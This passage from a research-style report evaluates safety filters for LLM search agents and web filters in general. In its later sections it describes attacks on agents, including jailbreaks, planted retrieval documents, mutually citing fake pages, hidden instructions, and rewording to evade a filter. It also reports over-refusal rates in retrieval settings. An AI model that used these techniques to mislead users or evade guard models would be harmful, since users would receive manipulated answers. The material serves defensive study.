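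On average, the filters returned the agents to roughly the level of the same models without search. This is about what one would expect, since a filter doesn't change the knowledge stored in the model's weights. Training changes how the model uses that knowledge, so it can bring agents well below that level.

However, about three-quarters of each filter's average improvement came from one test set, the WildTeaming jailbreaks. On that set, for example, the query filter cut Qwen's harmful answers from 86.8% to 70.2%, below its rate of 87.2% without search. Perhaps a blocked query sometimes leads the agent to give up on a request that it would otherwise have answered from memory. On the two sets of plainer requests, search had made both models more harmful, and the filters undid only 15% to 66% of that increase.

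Training generally worked better than filtering, but both filters left Llama with fewer harmful answers than the SafeSearch training method did. Training even raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to plainer requests, from 16.4% to 18.6% on the Red-teaming Resistance Benchmark and from 10.2% to 19.8% on StrongREJECT. It lowered the rate only on WildTeaming, the collection that supplied the harmful requests used in training. A developer therefore can't assume that a training method will work as well on a new model as it did on the one in the original paper.

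The figures for the SafeSearch training method are also open to doubt. Zhan and colleagues, who devised it, reported harmful answers on 2.2%, 0.2% and 1.9% of the three sets for the same Qwen model. When Shen and colleagues ran the method, they got 18.7%, 17.9% and 23.4%. Part of the gap probably comes from the judge, since Shen and colleagues instructed theirs to label any doubtful answer unsafe. But the two papers' results for Qwen without search on WildTeaming are fairly close, at 81.7% and 87.2%, so a stricter judge is unlikely to explain all of the rise from 1.9% to 23.4%. Researchers also have less reason to get the best results from a method that competes with their own.

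Two other judges, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also rated COMPASS ahead of the SafeSearch training method on Qwen, by about four percentage points. Shen and colleagues did not have these judges rescore the filters, but the filters were more than 20 points behind on Qwen in the main results, and a different judge would be unlikely to reverse that gap.

The test was also unfavourable to document screening because the agents, like Zhan and colleagues', searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A document filter might achieve more on the open web, where there is more for it to catch.

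In an appendix, Shen and colleagues added the same filters to agents trained only for accurate answers. The document filter cut the average rate of harmful answers from 43.9% to 22.0% for Llama, but only from 57.8% to 49.6% for Qwen. A filter's benefit evidently depends a good deal on the agent. Combining a filter with the SafeSearch training method or COMPASS might well help, since the safety-trained agents still sent some unsafe queries, but neither the main results nor the appendix includes such a combination.

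Filtering changed the agent's accuracy on general-knowledge questions by less than 1.5 percentage points, but such questions rarely look dangerous, so they are a poor test of overblocking. A bigger problem was that filtering made the agent take up to 11.6 times as long on one test set, partly because a guard model with 120 billion parameters was checking an agent with 7 billion. A smaller guard model would be faster but might miss more of what it should block.

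Training adds no such delay once it is finished. COMPASS took about 22 GPU hours, compared with 175 for the SafeSearch training method. But a developer who rents a closed model often can't train it, and a filter is then one of the few measures available.

### What the guard model responds to

Nawal and colleagues had the guard model, Llama Guard 3, label 1,498 web pages on the subjects of harmful requests, without giving it the requests. It flagged 18.8% of the pages that warned against the requested act and 39.4% of the pages that enabled it.

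The filter is right to pass a warning page, although the page's text can still make the agent less likely to refuse. Its failure to catch three-fifths of the enabling pages is harder to excuse.

They then tested joint judging on 577 pairs of requests and pages, using only pages that strongly opposed or directly enabled the requested act. In a second version, they kept the pages but replaced each harmful request with a neutral one to summarise the page. The table shows the share of pairs that the guard model flagged.

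| What the guard model received | With the harmful request | With the neutral request |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 97.1% | 0.0% |
| Page alone | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Request and page together | 86.1% | 35.0% |

In both columns, the guard model did worse when it judged the request and the page together than when it judged only the more informative of the two. In the middle column, the request alone worked better, and adding the page seems to have diluted the evidence in the request. With a neutral request, the request seems to have diluted the evidence in the page, and the guard model flagged fewer pages than when it saw only the page.

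A developer could instead run two separate checks and block if either raises an alarm. That rule would catch at least 97.1% of these pairs with the harmful request and 45.6% with the neutral one. It would also block many legitimate readers, because the guard model flagged 37.0% of the warning pages in this test. A safety officer should be able to get a summary of a page about responding to bomb threats.

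The guard model flagged none of 488 easy, harmless pairs built from trivia questions when it judged request and page together. The 37.0% is about twice the share of warning pages that it flagged in the earlier test, probably because the researchers presented the text differently.

Nawal and colleagues also applied Llama Guard 3 to each finished answer together with the harmful request behind it. This reduced the share of requests that ended in a harmful answer from 46.4% to 5.1% for agents that fetched a page, and from 24.6% to 3.6% for models without a page. An answer filter can catch harm from the model's own knowledge as well as from a page, which helps to explain why the answer filter did so much better than the retrieval filters in the COMPASS comparison. The two studies used different requests and judges, so their reductions aren't strictly comparable.

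The drawback was a false-positive rate of 21% to 25% for the agents, compared with 7% to 9% without retrieval. All the requests in this test were harmful, so the false positives were acceptable answers that the filter blocked. It might, for example, block an answer telling a man that reading a woman's messages is a crime. The test didn't measure how often the filter would block answers to legitimate requests, such as a nurse's.

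Giving the agent less of each page was no substitute for filtering. Six models gave harmful answers to 22.2% of requests without a page, 46.9% with whole pages, and 45.4% with only the five passages most relevant to the request. Summaries of 400 words reduced the rate to 38.9%. In the earlier experiments, the subject of the page was what weakened refusal, and passages that the retriever selects for their relevance to a harmful request are still about that subject.

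### A harmful aim in innocent pieces

A person can divide a harmful project into questions that many other people ask for good reasons. The agent may also do this unprompted, because it normally breaks a request into smaller searches. A guard model that screens each query separately may pass all of them. Shen and colleagues found that agents sometimes gave harmful answers even when a second model had classified all their queries as safe.

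A stricter guard model doesn't solve this problem, because the evidence lies in the combination of queries. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a particular harmful aim, and all such users send the same three queries. Each query also comes from one in ten of the other users. Only about 1% of the people who send a given query have the harmful aim, so a filter that blocked that query would almost always block an innocent person.

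If innocent users choose their queries independently, only one in 1,000 of them will send all three, and about half of the people who send all three will have the harmful aim. Real questions tend to come in groups, since somebody locked out of an account has several related things to look up. Sending all three would therefore be weaker evidence of a harmful aim than if the queries were independent, but still stronger evidence than any single query.

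Documents present the same difficulty, since the agent combines harmless pages only after a document filter has finished checking them.

The remedy depends on whether the agent or the user divided the project. If the agent did, the user's original message still contains the aim, and the developer can have the guard model check that message as well as the queries. Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.1% of the openly harmful requests in Nawal and colleagues' test, though a jailbreak would disguise the aim. If the user divided the project before typing anything, no single message contains the aim. A check would then need the whole conversation, and if the user spread the questions over several weeks, only a review of the account could connect them.

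### Unreliable pages and innocent users

The filters described so far deal with users who want something harmful. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied users who ask innocent questions and get bad pages in *SafeSearch: Automated Red-Teaming of LLM-Based Search Agents*. *Red-teaming* means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The SafeSearch red-teaming framework is unrelated to Google SafeSearch and the SafeSearch training method.

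Such pages are not rare. The researchers collected 8,933 top-ten Google results for 1,000 realistic queries. A language model classified 4.3% of these results as probable content farms, which are sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic.

Each of the framework's 300 tests combines an innocent question with one unreliable page. A language model writes the page, and the software adds it to genuine search results. The tests cover advertising, bias, harmful advice, misinformation and prompt injection. An agent fails if its answer shows the bad effect the page was meant to produce. GPT-4.1-mini failed 90.5% of the tests when it received the search results for the user's question, 77.8% when it could choose its own searches, and 57.4% in a research agent that checked for gaps and searched again.

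Dong and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-mini to filter out unreliable pages before they reached the agent. The filter caught 44.2% of these pages (its recall) and missed 55.8% (its underblocking), but it still cut failures by about half in the two agents they tested. A warning in the agent's instructions that some websites might be unreliable did little to reduce failures.

The same model could recognise many bad pages when asked to look for them, yet relied on such pages when answering a question. A separate check can therefore be useful even if the guard model is no more capable than the agent. However, the filter mostly caught pages that did not look trustworthy. For example, it would protect a mother's agent better from a crude advertisement for honey as a cough cure than from a page that gives the same advice but looks like a children's hospital's website.

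The tests were also easier for the filter because each contained only one bad page. If three pages make the same false claim and the filter has an independent 44.2% chance of catching each, it will catch all three only about 9% of the time. Chen, Ren and colleagues show why this is a concern in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026). They gave agents innocent questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced some search results with pages promoting a product or service. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended that product or service.

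Hidden instructions to the agent succeeded in 0.3% of cases, averaged over 13 models. A single page with forged credentials succeeded in 14.2%, three apparently independent pages that agreed in 24.8%, and three pages that also cited one another in 37.2%. Repeating the same source had no such effect. Overall success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

A filter that checks one page at a time is well suited to catching hidden instructions, but the models in this test already resisted nearly all of them. The more successful attacks relied on false agreement between pages, which can't be detected from any single page. Removing one of the three pages would still help, because the attacks succeeded more often when there were more distinct sources.

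Overblocking can do harm here too. Dong and colleagues found that agents failed more often when they received fewer search results, because fewer other pages competed with the bad one. A filter that removes good pages but misses the bad one could leave the agent worse off than no filter.

### Planted documents

Some agents search a collection that outsiders can add to, such as a company wiki or a support forum. An attacker can plant documents there to change the agent's answer to a particular question. A planted document usually has one part that makes the retriever rank it highly, often a copy of the expected question, and another that states the false answer. As few as five such documents can be enough to change the answer, even in a very large collection.

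Munir and colleagues look for three weaknesses in this kind of document. Their filter works on the 50 documents that the retriever returns:

- It computes new embeddings with a different model, sorts the documents into three groups by similarity and keeps the largest. An attacker who has tuned a document for one embedding model may not have fooled the other.
- It compares the opening of each document with the query, and discards documents that nearly repeat it.
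- If those checks disagree, a language model answers the question from its own knowledge, and the filter drops documents that strongly contradict that answer without evidence of a genuine update.

On three sets of questions, the first two checks reduced the share of successful attacks from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14%, and from 64% to 4%, and added only about 12 milliseconds per query. An attacker who knows about the filter can succeed more often by rewording the copied question. On one set, 32% of such attacks succeeded. Running the language-model check on every query lowered this to 15%, but took another 16 to 19 seconds.

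These checks have predictable limits. Keeping the largest group assumes that most of the documents are genuine. That is reasonable when five out of 50 are planted, but if an agent reads only the top five results, all five could be planted. The language-model check relies on what the model learned in training, so it offers little protection for questions about recent events or a company's internal affairs, which are common reasons to search.

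*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes other filters for tampering, which look for improbable wording, weight sources by their credibility, or compare documents to find claims with little support. Many of these filters assume that a planted document will look unusual, but that assumption is weaker now that attackers write fluent documents that fit the rest of the collection.

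The survey covers 64 papers mainly about attacks and 56 mainly about defences. In 42 of the attack papers, the attacker acts before retrieval, usually by planting content, but only four of the defence papers focus on checking or tracing the collection's contents. Xu and colleagues recommend more work on recording where each document came from. A company that knows who added a page to its wiki, and when, can question a page from an unknown account even if nothing in the text looks wrong.

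## Choosing how strict a filter should be

Many guard models can score how likely each page is to be harmful. The developer chooses a *threshold*, the score above which the tool layer blocks the page. A lower threshold catches more harmful pages but also blocks more harmless ones. Web filters for homes and schools offer the same choice as a short list of settings, and researchers have measured how many harmful pages each setting misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. Most of these measurements are 10 to 25 years old and concern pornography, so the error rates are a poor guide to current filters, although the arithmetic is the same for any filter.

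A single accuracy figure is not enough to make the choice. Virus Bulletin's *Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (2005) uses an example with 7,000 spam messages and 3,000 legitimate ones. A filter that catches all the spam but loses 73 legitimate messages, nearly one in 40, is 99.27% accurate. A filter that misses 70 spam messages but loses only three legitimate ones has the same accuracy. Most people would much prefer the second filter, because they can delete spam themselves but may never learn that a customer's order went missing.

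Spam researchers therefore plot how much legitimate mail a filter loses against how much spam it catches. *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* found that filters that read message content could remove 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate email. None of the web filters described below performs nearly as well.

### The Justice Department's study

The most careful measurements of web filters come from a court case. The Child Online Protection Act, a US law of 1998, required commercial pornography sites to check that visitors were adults. The Supreme Court blocked the law in 2004 and suggested that filtering software might work better. To revive the law, the Justice Department had to show that no less restrictive measure would achieve its purpose, so it commissioned a study of how well filters worked. Philip Stark, a Berkeley statistician on the study team, describes the results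 in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*.

Earlier tests had mostly used whatever pages were convenient, such as the results of a Google search for "free adult sex". Stark instead drew random samples, so that his results would apply to everything a user might find. The government used subpoenas to get the data, and Google fought its subpoena in court. Stark got 50,000 pages from Google's index, a million from the index of Microsoft's MSN, and about 1.3 billion searches made on AOL, MSN and Yahoo over a week. He also used the 685 most popular queries from the service Wordtracker.

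A team at the consultancy CRA International sorted part of this material by hand. Of the 63,105 pages that still worked, 60,833 had no nudity or reference to sex, and 1,382 were adult entertainment. The other 890 fell in between, for example because they showed nudity in an artistic or educational setting. The team then tested 15 filter settings on the adult pages and on random samples of the pages with no sexual content.

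The table shows six of the settings on pages from Google's index, where 1.1% of pages were adult. The last column is calculated from that base rate and the two error rates.

| Filter setting | Adult pages missed | Clean pages blocked | Clean pages blocked per adult page blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Mature Teen | 8.9% | 22.6% | 22 |
| CyberSitter Default | 12.7% | 3.6% | 3.7 |
| SafeEyes | 16.2% | 3.3% | 3.5 |
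| MSN Teen | 17.7% | 21.9% | 24 |
| ContentProtect Custom | 28.3% | 1.4% | 1.8 |
| Norton Default | 60.2% | 1.4% | 3.2 |

AOL's setting caught the most adult pages. Among 10,000 pages from the index, 110 are adult, and this filter blocks about 100 of them, or 91%. It also blocks 22.6% of the 9,890 clean pages, or about 2,235, which is about 22 clean pages for each adult one. The 91% figure is accurate but doesn't account for these blocked clean pages.

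Some of these filters are worse overall than others. MSN Teen missed twice as many adult pages as AOL's filter and blocked nearly as many clean ones. Norton Default missed twice as many adult pages as ContentProtect Custom and overblocked just as much. A developer should therefore compare several filters before adjusting the threshold of any one, because a better filter can reduce both errors.

Among the better filters, blocking the last few adult pages means blocking many more clean ones. For every 10,000 pages, switching from CyberSitter Default to AOL Mature Teen would block about four more adult pages and about 1,880 more clean ones, or roughly 450 clean pages for each additional adult page. This ratio is rough because the Google sample contained only about 110 adult pages, and the two filters differed on about four of them. The larger MSN sample gives a ratio of about 220 clean pages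 for each additional adult page.

The overblocking rates may be too low, because Stark tested overblocking only on pages with no sexual content, which leaves out the art and health pages that a filter is most likely to get wrong. But they could also be too high, and the judge in the case, Lowell Reed, did not accept them as reliable. AOL's setting, for example, also blocked violent content, so the study could count a page as wrongly blocked when the filter had done what it was set to do.

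Both sides used the study. The Sun Journal reported that during a break in the trial, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, which was challenging the law, said filters were "more than 90 percent effective, according to Stark". Reed agreed that filters were the better remedy, and the ACLU quoted him as writing that all but the worst of them were far more effective than the law would be. He thought it more important that a filter not fail to block a page than that it not block one wrongly, partly because a parent can unblock a page. That reasoning is much weaker for an agent's search results, where the user may not know that a page was filtered out.

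### How the base rate changes the result

The number of clean pages blocked for each adult page blocked is

overblocking × (1 − base rate) ÷ [(1 − underblocking) × base rate].

The same AOL setting gives very different results depending on where the pages come from.

| Source of the pages | Adult pages | Adult pages missed | Clean pages blocked | Clean per adult page blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
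| Google's index | 1.1% | 8.9% | 22.6% | 22 |
| Results of ordinary searches | 1.7% | 6.2% | 12.5% | 7.6 |
| Results of the most popular searches | 14.1% | 1.3% | 19.6% | 1.1 |

Between the index and ordinary searches, the ratio falls for two reasons of about equal size: adult pages are more common, and the filter blocks a smaller share of the clean ones. Between ordinary searches and the most popular ones, overblocking actually rises from 12.5% to 19.6%. The ratio falls anyway because adult pages are eight times as common, so far more of the blocks are correct. (The ratios in the table are Stark's. The rounded rates give 7.7 and 1.2 for the two kinds of search.)

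The filter also missed fewer adult pages among popular results, probably because filter companies review the most visited sites first. An agent that writes long, precise queries may reach obscure pages more often than a person does, and so benefit less from those reviews.

Stark found that AOL's filter missed 6.2% of adult results in ordinary searches. Its failure rate was 15.6% when he counted searches instead of pages, presumably because one missed page is enough for a search to count as a failure. An agent that reads many pages for each task has the same problem.

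### Which pages people lose

An average rate can hide that some subjects lose far more than others. Edelman gave an early example in *Empirical Analysis of Google SafeSearch*. In 2003 he ran about 2,500 searches with SafeSearch on and off, and collected 15,796 addresses that appeared only when it was off. They included the Library of Congress's index of US legislation, the front page of Northeastern University and many encyclopedia entries for children. The filter removed six of the first ten results for "sexuality". It dropped a peer-reviewed journal on the subject but kept a scientific society, and Edelman could find no sensible rule behind the difference.

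Google replied that it left out any page it knew only through links from other sites, because it had not visited the page and could not tell whether it contained pornography. Google SafeSearch therefore failed closed. Edelman found that 26.7% of the addresses were missing from Google's stored copies of pages, so this explanation accounts for at most about a quarter of the omissions. Search Engine Watch's *Harvard Criticizes Google's Adult Content Filter* objected that he had not tested any other search engine and had said little about how much pornography the filter kept out. He also chose the search terms himself, so his list shows that there were many errors but does not give an overblocking rate.

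His figures show how quickly small losses build up. Of the searches on US states and their capitals, 16% had at least one omission in the first ten results, and 98% had at least one in the first hundred. If every result had the same independent chance of omission, about 83% of searches would have had at least one in the first hundred. The filter evidently removed lower-ranked pages more often, which is a disadvantage for an agent that reads further down the list than a person would.

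The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that has long criticised mandatory filters, studied two filters used in American schools (EFF, 2003). It searched for topics from the official curriculums of three states and checked 973,215 results. N2H2's popular Bess filter blocked 3.24% of them. SurfControl blocked 0.28% with the categories that schools most often used, and 69.79% with every category switched on.

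The 97% to 99% overblocking that EFF reported is not directly comparable with Stark's 23%. Stark's figure is the share of clean pages that a filter blocked, while EFF's is the share of blocked pages that the law did not require schools to block. For Bess, that was 291 of the 294 blocked pages that the researchers could examine, or about 3.2% of everything in the search results. Pornography is very rare in searches about school subjects, so even a low error rate produced many more wrong blocks than right ones.

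Even 3.2% may be a harsh measure, because a school may have good reasons to block sites the law doesn't require it to, such as gambling or chat sites. By the filter companies' own definitions, between a third and a half of the blocked pages were miscategorized, which for Bess would be 1.1% to 1.6% of all results.

The errors were concentrated in particular subjects. In the California curriculum, Bess blocked 1.4% of results for mathematics, 7.0% for physical education and 7.3% for foreign languages. The foreign-language rate may be high because the company's reviewers couldn't read some of the pages. Bess also blocked 12% of results for a North Carolina topic on recognising depression and seeking help. It blocked 42% of results for a topic on hand washing, apparently because of pages about the Alanis Morissette song "Hands Clean".

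Health pages are especially important because people who search for them may have nobody to ask. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (2002), imitated a teenager's searches on 24 health topics and six pornographic ones. They ran the results through seven filters at two or three settings each.

| Setting | Pornography blocked | Health pages blocked |
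|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

The choice of setting mattered more than the choice of product. At the least restrictive setting, the seven filters blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of health pages, while moving from that setting to the strictest raised the overall rate from 1.4% to 24%. The strictest setting blocked almost five times as many health pages as the moderate one, but only one more pornographic page in a hundred.

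Even at the least restrictive setting, the filters blocked about 10% of the health pages that came up for some terms related to sex and homosexuality, such as "condoms" and "gay". According to NetFamilyNews' *Calibrated Internet filtering* (2002), they blocked 9% of pages about safe sex at that setting and 50% at the most restrictive.

*See No Evil* (2002), KFF's summary of a study it commissioned, concluded that filters could block pornography without much harm to health searches, provided that nobody used the strictest settings. But only one of 20 school districts and library systems in a survey chose the mildest setting, according to InternetNews' *Study: Net Filtering Blocks Useful Content*. The person who picks a setting often gets complaints about pornography but seldom learns that a teenager never found a health page.

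### Harmful pages that people cannot agree on

The pornography studies had the advantage that people mostly agree on what pornography is. Self-harm content is much harder to classify. *One Click Away*, a study by Jussim, Finkelstein and colleagues commissioned by Ofcom, ran 30 search terms on five search engines in March 2023 and classified 37,647 web, image and video results. Of these, 22% promoted self-injury, suicide or eating disorders, 22% were meant to prevent them, 23% were ambiguous and 33% were unrelated.

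The researchers left the search engines' safety filters off for web searches, so the 22% is a base rate, not a measure of how often filters fail. Ofcom's *Search engines can act as one-click gateways to self-harm and suicide content* (2024) gives the figure in its headline findings as one in five search results. That is accurate for these searches but not for everyone who looks up self-harm. The researchers included coded words that people use to avoid detection, and those words accounted for about 19 of the 22 percentage points, while ordinary terms accounted for about three.

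A developer could therefore justify a much stricter threshold when a query contains one of the coded words than when a user asks how to help a friend who is self-harming. The developer would need to update the list of words often, since people invent new ones once the old ones stop working.

Applying the strict threshold to the whole subject would be a mistake. These searches returned about as many pages that try to prevent self-harm as pages that promote it. The strictest school filters blocked 24% of health pages. If a filter blocked the same share of prevention pages, it would remove more than 500 of them out of 10,000 results.

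The ambiguous pages also make a filter hard to evaluate. One was a news video about eating disorders on social media, which was educational but described personal experiences in detail. Two trained people who classified the same result agreed only 69% of the time, and 63% when the topic was suicide. A developer who measures a filter against labels like these can't tell whether it is wrong 10% or 15% of the time, because much of the apparent error would come from the labels. It makes more sense to write down which ambiguous pages the filter should block, and then test whether it blocks them.

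### Whether blocking pages protects anyone

A filter can block most harmful pages in a test and still make little difference to people's lives. *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents*, by Przybylski and Nash, used interviews from 2015 with 515 British teenagers and their parents. Teenagers whose home broadband had a filter were no less likely to report a bad experience online. But the bad experiences included impersonation, stolen passwords and fraud, which a filter on web pages can hardly prevent. Only 2.0% of the teenagers reported seeing something sexual that made them uncomfortable, too few for the study to detect a small effect.

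Przybylski and Nash avoided this problem in their next study, *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), by asking only about sexual images and videos. They first analysed 2010 survey data from 13,176 pairs of parents and children, mostly from the European Union. In homes without a filter, 23% of the children had seen such material in the past year, compared with 16% in homes with one. On these figures, about 15 households would have to use a filter to protect one child. For particular kinds of material, the number ranged from 17 for nudity to 77 for violent pornography.

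Przybylski and Nash had decided that a filter would do too little to matter in practice if more than ten households had to use it to protect one child. That limit comes from medicine, where treatments may be expensive or have side effects. Protecting one child in 15 could be well worth it if the filter were free and blocked little else, but much less worthwhile if it also hid half of the pages about safe sex.

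They then surveyed 1,004 British teenagers and their parents, after publicly registering how they would analyse the answers. This time, about 39% of the teenagers had seen sexual material whether or not their parents used a filter. Among those with a filter, 14% had seen violent pornography, compared with 7% of those without one. The filters probably did not cause this difference. Neither survey assigned filters at random, and parents may turn one on because they are already worried.

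Poor filters are another possible explanation, since a filter that misses most of what it should catch can't be expected to protect many teenagers. *An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers' Web Filters* (Rowe and King, 2015) compared what British internet and mobile companies actually blocked with the categories they said they blocked. Underblocking ranged from 30% for O2 to 82% for TalkTalk, and overblocking from 2% for EE to 6% for BT. These rates are not directly comparable with Stark's because the companies' categories went well beyond pornography to include alcohol, dating and gambling.

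These results probably apply only partly to agents. A teenager with a filter at home can see the same material on a friend's phone, whereas an agent reads only what its tools return. A filter on those tools therefore covers everything the agent reads for the mother with the coughing baby. But a determined user can still search in an ordinary browser, and the British survey shows how little a filter may achieve when people have other ways to find the material.

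### Errors over a whole task

An agent may read dozens of pages for one task, and each is another chance for the filter to make a mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that an agent loses at least one harmless page is

1 − (1 − overblocking)ⁿ

where n is the number of harmless pages it tries to read.

| Overblocking | 10 pages | 50 pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
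| 5% | 40% | 92% |

A filter with an overblocking rate of 2%, as good as the best of the British companies, would wrongly block at least one page in 64% of the tasks in which an agent reads 50 pages. This usually does little harm, because the agent loses an average of one page out of 50 and the others often contain the same information. The loss is serious when the answer is on only one page, such as yesterday's recall notice for a cough syrup.

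In reality the errors aren't independent, because filters make more mistakes on some subjects than on others. Suppose a filter's overblocking rate is 0.5% on nine-tenths of an agent's tasks and 15.5% on the remaining tenth, which concern sexual health. The average is still 2%, but only 30% of tasks lose any pages. Ordinary tasks lose an average of one page for every four tasks, which hardly anyone would notice, while each sexual-health task loses nearly eight pages out of 50. A developer who looked only at the average couldn't distinguish this filter from one whose errors were spread evenly across tasks.

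The chance of missing a harmful page also grows with the number of pages a task retrieves. If 1% of pages are harmful, about 40% of tasks that retrieve 50 pages will include at least one. A filter that misses 10% of harmful pages reduces this to 5%, while one that misses 60%, like Norton's default setting, reduces it only to 26%. As with demotion, letting some harmful pages through may be tolerable for poor medical advice but not for hidden instructions.

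### Comparing blocked pages with wrongful refusals

Refusal training has its own form of overblocking, in which the model declines a harmless request, and search can make this worse. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built RAGRefuse, a test that gives a model a question with three, five or seven passages, some harmless and some harmful. One harmless question asks for the clinical steps in assessing chest pain, and its passages include a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

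Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Passages had little effect on Llama's refusal rate when all of them were harmless. One harmful passage between two harmless ones doubled the rate, and it kept rising as the number of harmful passages grew. Llama refused questions about chemistry most often, followed by medicine and law.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 53.4% figure. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, and in some tests every passage was harmful, so some of the "refusals" may have been statements that the passages did not contain the answer. The mixtures also contained far more harmful text than an agent would normally retrieve.

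Maskey and colleagues nearly eliminated these refusals by adjusting each model's internal activity while it wrote. They computed the average difference in activity between when the model answered harmless questions and when it wrongly refused them, then added a multiple of that difference at each step. Llama's wrongful refusals fell from 53.4% to 4.3%, and Qwen's fell to zero. But they chose the size of the adjustment using part of the test set, and their main results cover only harmless questions, so a developer would need to check that the adjusted model still refuses harmful ones.

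Earlier experiments found that retrieved text makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests. RAGRefuse suggests that harmful retrieved text can also make models more likely to refuse harmless requests. Both findings could hold if retrieved text distracts the model from what the user wants. Filtering out harmful passages should therefore reduce wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers, which gives developers another reason to do it.

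Both models in RAGRefuse are small and old, and current frontier models refuse far fewer harmless requests. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests in ordinary chat, and models failed to complete only 0.3% to 3.1% of legitimate or borderline coding tasks. These tests did not include harmful pages, so the rates could be higher for an agent that searches the open web.

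A blocked page and a refused request differ in how much they harm the user. A refusal rate of 1.6% leaves 16 of 1,000 users without an answer, but they know it and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A filter that wrongly blocks 2% of pages would remove at least one page from about 640 of 1,000 tasks that read 50 pages each. If the missing page was essential in one of every 40 of those tasks, 16 users would get a worse answer, and most of them wouldn't know. A developer comparing a filter with refusal training therefore has to measure how often the final answer gets worse, as well as how many pages the filter blocks.

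### Setting the threshold

A developer can start by estimating the base rate from the agent's own traffic. A general figure isn't reliable enough, because the share of adult pages in Stark's samples ranged from 1.1% to 14.1% depending on the source. The developer should draw pages at random from everything the agent tried to read, including pages the filter blocked, and have at least two people label each one. Labelling only the blocked pages, as EFF mostly did, shows what share of blocks are wrong but not how many harmful pages got through.

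The sample must be fairly large. If 10 pages in a sample of 1,000 are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, and 10 pages are far too few to measure underblocking. Labeling extra pages from subjects where harm is more common helps, as long as the developer gives them less weight in the total.

The next step is to decide how bad each kind of error is. This can't be measured exactly, but it is enough to estimate roughly how many harmless pages it would be worth losing to stop one harmful page. The answer depends on what a missed page can do and on how easily somebody can undo a wrongful block. *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* points out that appeals, quick overrides and corrections can make errors less harmful even when they don't make them rarer.

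For each stricter setting, the table shows how many more harmless pages the filter blocks for each additional harmful one. The developer can then compare that number with the most they would accept. The table applies the rates that Richardson and colleagues measured to 10,000 pages, only as an illustration.

| Change of setting | If 1% of pages are harmful | If 22% of pages are harmful |
|---|---|---|
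| No filter to least restrictive | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| Least restrictive to moderate | 119 | 4.3 |
| Moderate to most restrictive | 1,881 | 67 |

Suppose the developer would accept blocking up to 50 harmless pages to stop one additional harmful page. At a base rate of 1%, the least restrictive setting is the right choice, because the moderate one blocks 119 more harmless pages for each additional harmful page it stops. At 22%, the rate in the self-harm searches, the moderate setting is worth using, but the strictest is still not. Because the right setting varies by subject even when the developer accepts the same tradeoff, one global threshold will be too strict for some subjects and too lax for others.

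If the guard model gives a probability instead of a few settings, the rule is simpler. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful page and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. For a page with probability q of being harmful, letting it through has an expected cost of q × M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × B. The filter should block the page when

q > B ÷ (M + B).

If letting a harmful document through is 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any document whose probability of being harmful is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. For hidden instructions that could make the agent send a user's emails to a stranger, a developer might choose a ratio of 1,000 to 1, which lowers the threshold to about 0.1%.

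This rule works only if the probabilities are right for the agent's traffic, and a guard model tuned on a collection that is half harmful will greatly overestimate the probability of harm. The developer can correct for this by converting the score to odds and multiplying by the odds of harm in real traffic. A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. If 1% of real pages are harmful, the odds in traffic are 1 to 99, so the corrected probability is 1%, and the page passes at the 2% threshold. Without the correction, the filter would block this page and similar ones.

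The acceptable ratio of harmless pages lost to harmful pages stopped also differs between users. A school might keep 50 to 1 for 13-year-olds, while a hospital whose nurses look up overdoses might accept only 3 to 1, because a missing page could delay treatment. Even at a base rate of 22%, the hospital should then use the least restrictive setting, since the moderate one loses 4.3 harmless pages for each harmful page it stops. The developer doesn't need to guess who each user is, because the organisation that holds the account can choose the setting for its own staff or pupils.

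Before choosing a threshold, the developer should measure overblocking separately for the subjects and groups it is most likely to affect, such as sexual health, depression, and pages in languages that the guard model handles badly. If the filter blocks 1% of pages overall but 10% of those a gay teenager is likely to look for, changing the overall threshold won't solve the problem. The filter needs a separate threshold for that subject, or a better guard model.

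## Limiting what the tools can reach

A threshold affects only the pages that the filter checks. Suppose the developer of the mother's agent puts a filter on its search tool that stops 90 of every 100 harmful pages. The agent also has a browser for filling in forms and a command line for calculations, and both can download web pages without a check. When the search tool withholds the page that recommends honey, the agent may find a link to it on a parenting forum and open it in the browser. If the agent recovers half of the 90 withheld pages this way, it receives those 45 as well as the 10 that the filter missed, and underblocking rises from 10% to 55%. A test of the search tool alone would still show 10%.

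This design breaks a principle of computer security called *complete mediation*. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, this covers every tool that can reach a page, a file or a mailbox. The developer can remove network access from the browser and the command line, or send all the agent's traffic through one checkpoint that applies the same rules to everything.

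Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended *fail-safe defaults*, which means denying access unless someone has permitted it. With this default, an agent can't open a site until someone approves it.

Most checks in the tool layer compare an address, an action or a recipient with a rule, rather than judging what a text means as a guard model does. The same call under the same conditions therefore always gets the same verdict.

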